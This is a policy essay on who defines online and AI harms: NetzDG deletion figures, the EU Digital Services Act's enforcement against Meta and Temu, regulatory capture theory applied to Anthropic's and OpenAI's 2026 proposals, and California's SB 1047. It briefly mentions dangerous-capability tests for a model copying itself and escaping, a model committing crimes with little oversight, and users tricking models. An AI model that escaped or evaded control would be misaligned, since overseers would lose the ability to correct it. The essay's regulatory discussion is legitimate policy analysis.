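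They also feared that firms would delete too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network expects to lose €1,000 for each illegal post it wrongly keeps and €10 for each legal post it wrongly deletes. It would then lose less money by deleting any post with more than about a 1% chance of being illegal (at 1%, the expected loss is €10 for keeping the post and €9.90 for deleting it). In practice the incentive was weaker because the authorities reserved fines for systematic failures rather than single mistakes.

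The first official reports did not show mass deletion. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, collected the figures for January to June 2018:

| | Items reported | Reports that led to removal or blocking |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook** | 1,704 | 21% |
| **YouTube** | More than 200,000 | 27% |
| **Twitter** | 264,818 | 11% |

Facebook's low number is suspicious because it had far more German users than Twitter but received less than 1% as many complaints. Heldt attributes this to Facebook's complaint procedure, which was harder to recognise than the law required. In July 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for publishing incomplete figures.

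The law listed 22 offences, but Facebook, the largest network in the country, made most of its removals under its own community standards instead. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material, noted that this was tempting because such removals avoided the law's potentially severe liabilities.

### What 43,497 deleted comments can prove

Critics of such laws often cite The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden*. Researchers collected 1,276,731 comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in the three countries and found that 43,497 disappeared over two weeks in June and July 2023. Legal experts then judged whether the deleted comments had broken national law.

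The great majority of the deleted comments were legal. In Germany, the legal share was 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube. The lowest share was 87.5%, on YouTube in France. More than half of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion. The think tank suggested that platforms might be deleting legal speech to avoid fines, and that Germany's law might explain why its figures were highest.

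The share of deletions that were legal is a poor test of that theory, because it depends heavily on how much illegal speech people post. A better test is how many legal comments disappeared out of every thousand that people wrote, which the study's deletion rates make it possible to calculate:

| Legal comments deleted per 1,000 posted | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | 5.8 | 113 |
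| **France** | 11.0 | 63 |
| **Sweden** | 4.4 | 39 |

Germany lost the most legal comments on YouTube, but on Facebook France lost almost twice as many as Germany, although France had no equivalent of NetzDG in force. If fear of fines were the main cause of these removals, as the theory holds, Germany should have lost the most on both platforms.

The researchers also could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Mchangama (2024), who runs the think tank, acknowledges other possible causes in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*, including the platforms' own widening hate speech policies and pressure from campaigners and the press. A study of deleted comments also can't establish how many illegal ones stayed up, so it can't show whether over-removal is the bigger problem.

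The figures support the conclusion that companies and page owners, far more than legislators, decide what Europeans can't say in a comment section, and that the criminal code is rarely the reason a comment disappears.

### Britain drops "legal but harmful"

Britain considered going further than Germany but decided against it. The Online Safety Bill of March 2022 would have let ministers list kinds of content that were legal but harmful to adults. The biggest services would have had to assess the risks of such content and state in their terms of service how they would treat it, though they could have chosen to leave it up.

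Opponents feared that companies would delete anything on a minister's list to stay out of trouble. Kemi Badenoch, then running for the Conservative leadership, said the bill was "legislating for hurt feelings". The government removed the duty in November 2022, and the Online Safety Act became law a year later without it.

Parliament kept a list of content harmful to children, covering pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. For adults, the Act requires the largest services to let each user choose whether to filter out some legal material, such as abuse based on race or religion. Otherwise, those services must apply the rules they have written in their own terms.

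This was probably the right decision about speech, for the reasons given earlier against letting governments decide which opinions people may read. It also means that companies still define the harm for most legal speech between adults. The regulator can only hold a company to its own rules, and the company can rewrite them if it finds them burdensome.

### Europe asks the platforms to assess themselves

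The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), these companies must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, including illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors; and "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental well-being. They must then mitigate the risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $10 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue.

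The Act comes close to what Bickert wanted. It mostly regulates procedures, and it doesn't list the legal posts that a platform must remove. Here is how the three laws divide the work of defining a harm:

| | Harm | Threshold | Measurement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany, 2017** | 22 existing offences | "Manifestly unlawful", as the company judges it | Company reports, twice a year | Fines up to €50 million |
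| **Britain, 2023 (most legal content for adults)** | Whatever the company's terms prohibit | Set in the company's terms | Company's records, open to the regulator | Fines up to £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is higher |
| **EU, 2022** | Broad systemic risks | "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation | Company's annual assessment, with an audit | Fines up to 6% of turnover |

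The first assessments were due in 2023, and the public saw them in November 2024. A group of civil society organisations reviewed them in spring 2025 and complained that they focused on what users post, and contained too little about how the platforms' own design creates risk and too little data to show whether the safeguards worked.

The Commission has since reached similar conclusions about individual companies. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes two cases. Temu, an online marketplace, had based its assessment on general information about online shopping without checking whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram was "incomplete and arbitrary" because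 Meta had not properly considered outside evidence of how many children that age used the platforms.

In the latest and most detailed case, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram generated billions of views in the EU. Many used AI-generated images of public figures to sell fake investments. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If the finding stands, Meta recorded the same risk four years in a row and was able to carry on under the law until officials looked closely.

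### How company habits become law

One risk here is what the American sociologist Lauren Edelman called legal endogeneity. When a law is vague, the firms it governs work out what compliance looks like, and regulators and judges gradually accept the firms' answer as what the law means.

Edelman's main example was the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited discrimination at work without specifying what a fair employer had to do. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity officers and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another as protection against lawsuits, and they became standard. Judges then began to treat a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer was fair, sometimes without asking whether it worked. In 2011 Edelman and her colleagues published an analysis of about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to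 1999 and found that this deference had grown.

A grievance procedure can do good, and a new law has to get its details from somewhere, but a procedure becomes a problem when it replaces the result it was meant to produce. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes research that found the same pattern in privacy, where companies produced extensive documentation that did little to protect anyone. The paper also reports interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These employees could get a product changed when they presented the change as a matter of regulation or product quality, but they had little success with other ethical concerns because they had no authority over the product. Vague regulation therefore weakens the best argument they have for changing a product.

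On a social media platform, this process might involve prevalence, the share of views that are of prohibited content. Suppose a network reports that 2 in every 10,000 views are of hate speech, to use invented numbers. Its rivals report similar figures, auditors start to treat that rate as normal, and a regulator with no figure of its own accepts it as reasonable mitigation. The industry's average has then become the legal threshold without a vote. If the network later narrows its definition of hate speech so that half of those views no longer count, its reported rate falls to 1 in 10,000 even though the posts are the same.

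Legal endogeneity is a tendency that regulators can resist. The Commission did so when it rejected Temu's and Meta's assessments. Sarah K reports that the Commission also increasingly uses its own guidelines on protecting minors as a benchmark, a standard the platforms did not write. It fined Temu €200 million and backed the company's plan for improvement in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). In July it fined another marketplace, AliExpress, the equivalent of $630 million, which South China Morning Post's *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (2026) described as the largest fine under the Act up to then.

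But the cases that have gone furthest concern unsafe toys and other illegal goods, which product law already defines. The Commission will find it much harder to say how much harm to "civic discourse" is too much, and the platforms may well end up deciding that through their own assessments.

### Meta turns against the rules

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, drop many restrictions on posts about subjects such as immigration and gender, and use its automatic filters mainly for illegal content and severe violations. He accused Europe of passing "an ever-increasing number of laws institutionalizing censorship" and said Meta would work with Trump to resist foreign governments that pressed American companies to censor more.

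There was a decent argument for part of this, since the filters had removed a great many harmless posts. Meta reported that spring that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen only slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. But these figures come from Meta and depend on its own definitions. In January it had also narrowed its rules on hateful conduct, for example by letting users call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Bickert had predicted in 2020 that companies might improve their scores this way. Nothing suggests that this was Meta's motive, but the rule change makes the figures from before and after it harder to compare.

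The Oversight Board could not stop any of Meta's changes. In April 2025 it criticised the company for announcing them hastily and without saying whether it had considered their effect on human rights.

Later that year Meta faced the kind of rule on political advertising that Zuckerberg had wanted in 2019. An EU regulation that took effect in October set common standards for identifying political advertisers and covered ads about issues as well as candidates. Meta stopped running political ads in the EU, calling the requirements unworkable and the definitions uncertain. It may have had good reasons, since the regulation also limits how advertisers can use personal data to target people, which Zuckerberg had not asked for, and Google withdrew too. Still, Meta did not show much deference by asking for a definition and then leaving the market when it got one.

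Something similar happened with reporting tools. In 2020 Bickert listed "user-friendly channels for reporting content" first among the systems that regulation could require, and warned that a company might be tempted to make its appeals hard to find. The DSA required such channels. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had made it unnecessarily hard for users to report illegal content. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that a user needed between 11 and 20 clicks to reach the tools. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's binding promise to cut this to two clicks within four months, and to remove language that officials called "emotionally manipulative", such as messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer before reporting a post.

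That settlement is a success for the law and for the idea that companies should get rules on procedure. But it came more than two and a half years after the case opened, and Meta's designers could presumably have made the fix in weeks. The Commission is still investigating how Meta handles disinformation and the visibility of political content. When journalists asked why there were no similar agreements in other cases, a spokesperson said the platforms had not offered strong enough commitments.

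### From users' posts to a model's answers

The DSA now also applies to an AI product. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, who are only some of its users there. It is unsettled whether OpenAI's duties extend to ordinary conversations, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess anyway.

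OpenAI will therefore write the first official account of the systemic risks ChatGPT poses to Europeans. The experience with Meta and Temu suggests that this account may go unchallenged for years unless the Commission has outside evidence. The access the Act gives independent researchers could therefore matter more than the assessment itself.

Legal endogeneity is an even greater danger for the laws on dangerous capabilities that developers have proposed, which put no number on "significant" or "severe" risk. If the first dozen risk reports under such a law each described a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe as acceptable, an agency that rejected the same risk in the thirteenth would have to explain why it had accepted the others.

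Facebook's best excuses don't apply well to AI developers. Bickert argued that platforms are "intermediaries, not speakers", because other people write the posts, and that a company could not function if it had to approve every post in advance. But an AI developer trains the system that produces the answers. Its control is incomplete, because users can still trick a model into saying something the developer tried to prevent. Still, the developer can test the model on thousands of dangerous requests before anyone else uses it, while Facebook could not test posts that had not yet been written.

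Facebook also had to apply its rules to billions of posts in dozens of languages, usually without knowing whether the writer was joking. An AI developer deciding whether a model gives too much help with pathogens makes one decision per model and can spend weeks on it, so the developer can hardly claim to have too many cases and too little context.

AI developers have one better reason than Facebook had to ask for public definitions. Germany could take 22 offences from a criminal code that judges had been interpreting for decades, but no code specifies how much a machine may improve a novice's chances of making a weapon. Legislators therefore have to start almost from nothing, and they need the developers' help.

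AI developers also have less room for error than social media companies. A platform can restore a post that it deleted by mistake, and the Commission could wait for four annual reports and see that the scams were still there. A laboratory that released a new model every four months would release about ten between Meta's first assessment and the Commission's finding. If one of them helped somebody start a pandemic, the regulator would find out that the assessment was wrong only after the pandemic had begun. That is a strong reason to have somebody outside the company check the assessment before the release.

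## Regulatory capture: what it means and who would gain

AI companies are helping to write the laws that would put outsiders in charge of checking their models. Critics on the American left and right both call this regulatory capture, but some think the resulting laws would crush small competitors, while others think they would be too weak to restrain anybody.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit, above all by keeping competitors out. In the early 1930s, for example, American railways wanted states to limit the weight of trucks. Stigler found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they carried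 freight over long distances.

Voters put up with this because the benefits of a bad rule go to a few, while its costs are spread across many. Dickinson (2026) applies this point to technology in *Law Proofing the Future*. Suppose a rule moves $300 million a year from 300 million people to three companies. Each person loses $1, too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist over. Each company gains $100 million, so it can spend $10 million defending the rule and still come out far ahead.

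Ernesto Dal Bó's review of the field, "Regulatory Capture" (2006), distinguishes a broad and a narrow meaning of the term. In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which includes much of ordinary politics. In the narrow sense, capture occurs when a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that is supposed to control it. The main worry about AI, that a company will shape a statute before any agency exists, falls outside the narrow sense.

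Daniel Carpenter and David Moss give a more useful definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They say an industry has captured its regulation when it deliberately steers that regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

Lobbying alone doesn't meet this standard, because a lobbyist may fail or may give legislators accurate information they need. Nor does an interest that an industry shares with the public. Airlines want safe aircraft because crashes frighten customers, and passengers gain from the same rules. A rule can also favour large firms by accident. If every restaurant pays $2,000 a year for hygiene inspections, a small café will notice the expense more than a chain will, even though the inspections are meant to prevent food poisoning.

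Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which an industry uses its influence to weaken or remove rules. This differs from Stigler's example of the railways, which wanted more regulation of trucks. Anyone who accuses AI companies of capture should say which kind they mean.

### How a rule can pay for itself

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this strategy in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company alleged that large operators had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The heavily mechanised large mines could afford the wages, but small mines that relied on manual labour could not.

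An AI safety law could have the same effect. Suppose audits and reports cost every covered company $25 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.05%. The larger company could recover its $25 million by taking customers from the smaller one. If it keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it would need $50 million in new sales, a tenth of the smaller company's revenue.

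Rules like this can attract respectable support. The economist Bruce Yandle explained why in 1983 with a story about laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they had no legal competition that day. The Baptists made the public argument, and both groups got what they wanted. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted protection from start-ups as the bootleggers.

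With AI, the same person can be both a Baptist, who supports a rule on principle, and a bootlegger, who profits from it. An Anthropic researcher may sincerely believe that AI could kill millions of people and also own shares that a well-drafted law would make more valuable. But the two groups split when a bill suits only one of them. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, the company "found itself on the defensive" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*), and much of the anger came from safety advocates. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Such anger among Baptists is a useful sign that a bill contains something only the bootleggers asked for.

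Companies can also control the information that regulators depend on. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for cases where well-resourced companies gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit. Suppose five AI developers each file a 2,000-page risk report twice a year. A reviewer who reads 50 pages a day would need 400 working days just to read a year's reports, without checking any of their claims. This can happen without any company intending it, though an agency could require short summaries. A developer can also benefit from disclosing too little, because it may hold the only copy of a test result that the regulator needs but doesn't know to ask for.

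### Who pays under Anthropic's June proposal

Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that exceed 10²⁵ training operations and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, only a small number of companies would qualify. The table applies both criteria, and the $25 million bill, to four invented companies.

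| | AI revenue | AI research spending | Largest model (operations) | Covered? | $25 million would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maker of small custom models** | $40 million | $20 million | 4 × 10¹⁹ | No | 62.5% of revenue |
| **Laboratory without a product** | None | $1.2 billion | 10²⁶ | Yes | 2.1% of research spending |
| **Growing challenger** | $501 million | $700 million | 10²⁶ | Yes | 5% of revenue |
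| **Market leader** | $50 billion | $20 billion | 10²⁷ | Yes | 0.05% of revenue |

The exemption works as Anthropic says, since the company that $25 million would ruin pays nothing. Anthropic itself is covered. Among the covered companies, though, the burden is heaviest on the challenger, which has just become big enough to worry the leader. If the challenger keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs another $125 million in sales to cover the $25 million cost of crossing the $500 million threshold. It might stay below the threshold for a while or sell itself to a larger company, and the leader would welcome either.

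The number of such challengers is unclear. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED wrote that a handful of promising startups could, now that a competitive model costs billions of dollars to develop.

Congress could remove most of this disadvantage by charging companies in proportion to their size. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would take $25 million from the leader and about $250,000 from the challenger. Anthropic lists pooled funding for evaluators, such as an industry fund, as an option, and wants fines to rise with a company's worldwide revenue. A company that mainly wanted to burden smaller rivals would be unlikely to suggest either.

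Anthropic would still gain something, because it already does much of what the framework requires. If it already spent $20 million a year on this work, the law would add $5 million to its costs and $25 million to those of a rival that did nothing. But every careful company gains in this way when the law requires careless competitors to do the same work. A factory that already treats its waste gains when its competitors have to stop dumping theirs in the river, and the people downstream benefit too.

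### Sacks and the small custom models

David Sacks was criticizing Amodei's November plan when he complained about fixed costs and small custom models. That plan may differ in scope from the June framework, so checking his complaint against the framework can't show whether it is true of the plan. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he objected to a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations, which he said was about 100 times below the leading models.

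He is right that a cutoff of 10²⁵ operations is low. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so training a model at the cutoff takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Plenty of start-ups can raise that much. Ball made the general point in 2025 that any fixed threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

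A law with only the compute threshold would therefore deserve much of Sacks's criticism. But the June framework also has the size test, which exempts a start-up that can raise little more than $14 million.

Small custom models are even further below the compute cutoff. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. A company that adapts a model with 7 billion parameters, using a billion tokens of its own documents, needs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/240,000 of the cutoff. If the law also counted the computing power that somebody else had used to train the original model, a company could cross the cutoff with a week's work, though the size test would still exempt it unless it was large.

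Sacks's objection to the leaked October draft was more careful. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He may turn out to be right about companies the size of the growing challenger. His objection supports raising the thresholds over time, and Anthropic's framework already proposes reviewing them every year.

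The November plan also has a cost that Sacks leaves out of his argument. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much better model to help build the next one. If the leader's next model would add $5 billion a year to its revenue, and the wait delays that model by 60 days, the leader loses about $820 million, more than 30 times its bill for audits. A company with no model near the frontier loses nothing and gets two months to catch up.

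The leader might recover some of this loss if its closest rivals have to wait too. But a company that wanted a law to entrench its lead would be unwise to ask for a waiting period. The audits fit the theory of raising rivals' costs much better than the waiting period does.

### What researchers have found

"How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024), the best-known study of capture in AI policy, draws on interviews that Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues held with 17 specialists. The specialists worried more about weak rules than heavy ones. They mainly feared that industry influence would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. These fears are closer to corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, than to Stigler's example of railways using regulation against their competitors.

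The researchers also asked how companies exert influence. The specialists mentioned these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| **Setting the agenda** | 15 |
| **Advocacy** | 13 |
| **Influence over academics** | 10 |
| **Managing information** | 9 |
| **Status and prestige** | 7 |
| **Influence over the media** | 7 |

Seventeen interviews can show which channels specialists notice, but not how well those channels work. The interviews also predate the companies' 2026 proposals, so the same specialists might answer differently today.

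Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in "Anti-Regulatory AI" (2025) that companies use safety techniques to influence the law as well as to make products safer, which is one way to set the agenda. Some privacy methods, such as training on synthetic data, can help a company place its work outside the reach of existing rules. Companies can also use evaluations and alignment research to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The argument is conceptual, with examples, so it doesn't establish how often companies do this on purpose. But it fits the White House accord of September rather well, since the companies promised procedures and no public body set a limit.

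The largest recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found little information capture in public comments. The researchers collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded mass mailings and comments under two pages, which left 2,664 comments, then used software to extract every source the commenters cited.

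Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of equal length, and university commenters cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming agencies with technical evidence. Companies didn't stand out for citing their own work, either. A little over half of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, and 38 commenters from several sectors accounted for 55% of those citations.

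The researchers conclude that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. They also note that businesses cited less evidence while calling for evidence-based policy, which the researchers suspect may be a way to delay regulation.

This is a careful count, but it can't rule out much. The researchers excluded attachments, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put most of its material. They counted trade associations separately from the companies they usually represent, although the associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Counting citations to material that other people can read also misses a laboratory's real advantage, which is test results that nobody else has. The researchers could not measure whether the comments changed any rule. In another study they cite, which covered 854 federal rules, roughly two-thirds of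 agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. If the companies do have unusual influence, they probably exert it in meetings, hearings and the press.

### An agreement to slow down

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had entered an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

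The subscribers' theory has some basis. They pay for access to models that keep improving, and if four rivals agree to improve them more slowly, they get less for their money. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), on the conservative site The Patriot Post, includes a blunt version of the complaint: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed on something. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself amount to a conspiracy, and several executives praising the same essay looks more like similar behaviour than an agreement. If there was an agreement, good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among members was justified because low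 bids led to unsafe buildings.

AI laboratories may jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, but they take a serious legal risk if they agree among themselves to slow down. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby together even if their aim is to hurt a rival. Amodei's November plan, which asks for legislation, is therefore on firmer legal ground than Altman and Brockman's call for laboratories to agree on common limits.

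Antitrust law allows developers to lobby for rules, which can lead to capture, but restricts the private agreements between them that might reduce the danger from AI soonest. This is awkward for safety but has some logic, because legislators can refuse a bad request, whereas outsiders have no say in a private agreement.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts under the title "AI & Antitrust". Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems right for sharing safety findings, such as evidence that a training method taught a model to escape. Ball's idea of passing such information through the government or another third party would reduce the risk further. Guidance is less suitable for an agreement on pace, because competitors should not settle release dates in private. If the public needs a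 slower pace, Congress can require one by statute, whereas an antitrust waiver would let the laboratories choose the limit.

### The best case for the critics

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the best case from the left. He believes Amodei is sincere and that a race for profit makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company can revise them whenever they hinder it. He compares evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

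Karpf's most persuasive argument is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for $80,000 will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and may not want to annoy the company in the meantime. If somebody matches Anthropic's salaries, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors.

A law could reduce this problem without solving it. Anthropic's framework mentions cooling-off periods, which would make evaluators wait before they join a developer, and Amodei's November plan would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. That requirement would answer Karpf's complaint that supervisors work in banks only because the government requires them. But bank supervisors also take jobs at banks, so a legal mandate alone wouldn't stop evaluators from taking jobs at the developers they evaluate.

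Karpf's claim that the proposals all benefit Anthropic fits the proposal about evaluators better than it fits Amodei's later ones. Ten weeks after Karpf wrote, Amodei asked for a waiting period and a government power to block training, both of which would hurt a leading laboratory a great deal.

From the right, Dickinson argues that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general law, such as the rules on negligence and fraud. People marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The resulting statutes protect existing companies and go out of date because agencies struggle to revise them. Courts, by contrast, can apply old principles to new facts one case at a time, without having to predict where the technology is going.

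The argument for relying on general law is strong for chatbots that defame people but weak for pandemics. Suppose a company worth $50 billion sells a model that causes $1 trillion of damage. A court can take at most $50 billion, so the company would bear only a twentieth of the harm and has far too little reason to be careful. General law also lets the largest laboratories release what they like until something goes wrong, an advantage that the theory of capture should account for.

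### Interested parties can be right

DuPont, then the world's largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years before coming out in favour of international limits in 1986. It stood to make money from substitutes that smaller producers would struggle to develop. But CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted them, became one of the most successful environmental treaties. Rejecting the limits because DuPont stood to gain would have been a serious mistake.

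The same caution applies to people who oppose AI rules. In the earlier example, a leader that avoided a 60-day wait saved $820 million and one that avoided the audits saved $25 million, so having no law can be worth more to a large laboratory than a law that hurts its rivals. Investors in start-ups also have an interest, and Andreessen and Sacks have both made careers as technology investors. They may still be right about fixed costs. Suspicion about motives can't settle the question, because nearly everybody who knows enough to argue about it has something to gain.

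In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) takes a sensible position between these camps. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is necessary, but he doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

### What would prove it

Carpenter set out a demanding test in a chapter of the 2013 book. Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry acted deliberately in a way that could plausibly have caused the move. A rule that matches what a company wanted does not meet this test by itself.

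Congress has not enacted any of the companies' proposals, so there is no federal rule they could have captured. The states provide slightly more evidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. Capture would produce that pattern, but so would cautious legislators copying measures they knew to be workable.

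The companies' proposals can at least show what they want. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Khan's review of OpenAI's June blueprint, observes that the blueprint specifies preemption far more fully than its thresholds, measurements or the bodies that would assess models. The most developed part is therefore the one that would free OpenAI from state laws. This may be because preemption is easy to write and thresholds are hard, but the difference in detail still suits the company.

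Anthropic's conduct is better evidence, because the company published one position and circulated another. In June it wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless federal rules were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework. The draft it circulated in October offered preemption with weaker rules. Hashim points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators under this draft. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

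A provision like that spares the company that proposed it. The company's intent remains in doubt. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic fears a government that enforces rules against Anthropic more than it worries about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. That fear is understandable after the Pentagon's ban. It explains why the company would want a court involved, but it explains the one-sided instruction to the judge much less well. But six weeks after the leak, Amodei said that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can build on, which is very different from the October text.

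There is decent evidence that one company drafted a law partly for its own protection, but no proof yet that any company has captured AI regulation. Proof would probably require documents, such as emails showing that a company knew a clause would keep dangerous models on the market and pressed for it anyway, or that it had estimated what an audit would cost a particular rival. Legislators would also have to adopt the clause against the advice of their own experts. Stigler didn't need emails because he could compare truck limits across dozens of states, but there are too few AI safety laws for that kind of comparison. For now, the wording that Anthropic promised to rewrite is worth watching, because the company knows which provisions its critics consider self-serving.

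## How AI companies responded when lawmakers wrote definitions

Lawmakers had been writing definitions of AI harm for two years before Anthropic circulated its own bill. A company that sincerely wants government to define a harm should engage when a government offers a definition. It can reject a bad one, but it should say which words it would change and how.

### Altman asks for licences

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and take the licence away from developers who broke its safety standards. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape, and outside experts would audit the results.

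OpenAI put the request in writing four weeks later, in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). It suggested that developers might need a licence, much as airlines and banks do, to create any model likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". It added that licensing the suppliers of computing power could help with enforcement. OpenAI didn't say how capable a model had to be, or what would show that it was safe. But it accepted one of the toughest consequences a regulator can impose, since a developer without a licence could not start building such a model.

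In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Chinese laboratories had come much closer to American ones since he called for licences, which was a reason to reconsider. But the models had also become more capable, which was his original reason for wanting licences.

### California's first attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It defined "critical harm" as any of the following:

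- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that, with limited human oversight, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and not release one that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill gave no figure for "mass casualties" and left courts to decide what was reasonable.

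OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in a letter that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. He wrote mostly about who should regulate and little about what should count as critical harm. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta argued that it would discourage companies from publishing models for anyone to download, because developers might be held responsible for what other people did with them. Elon Musk called the decision "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill.

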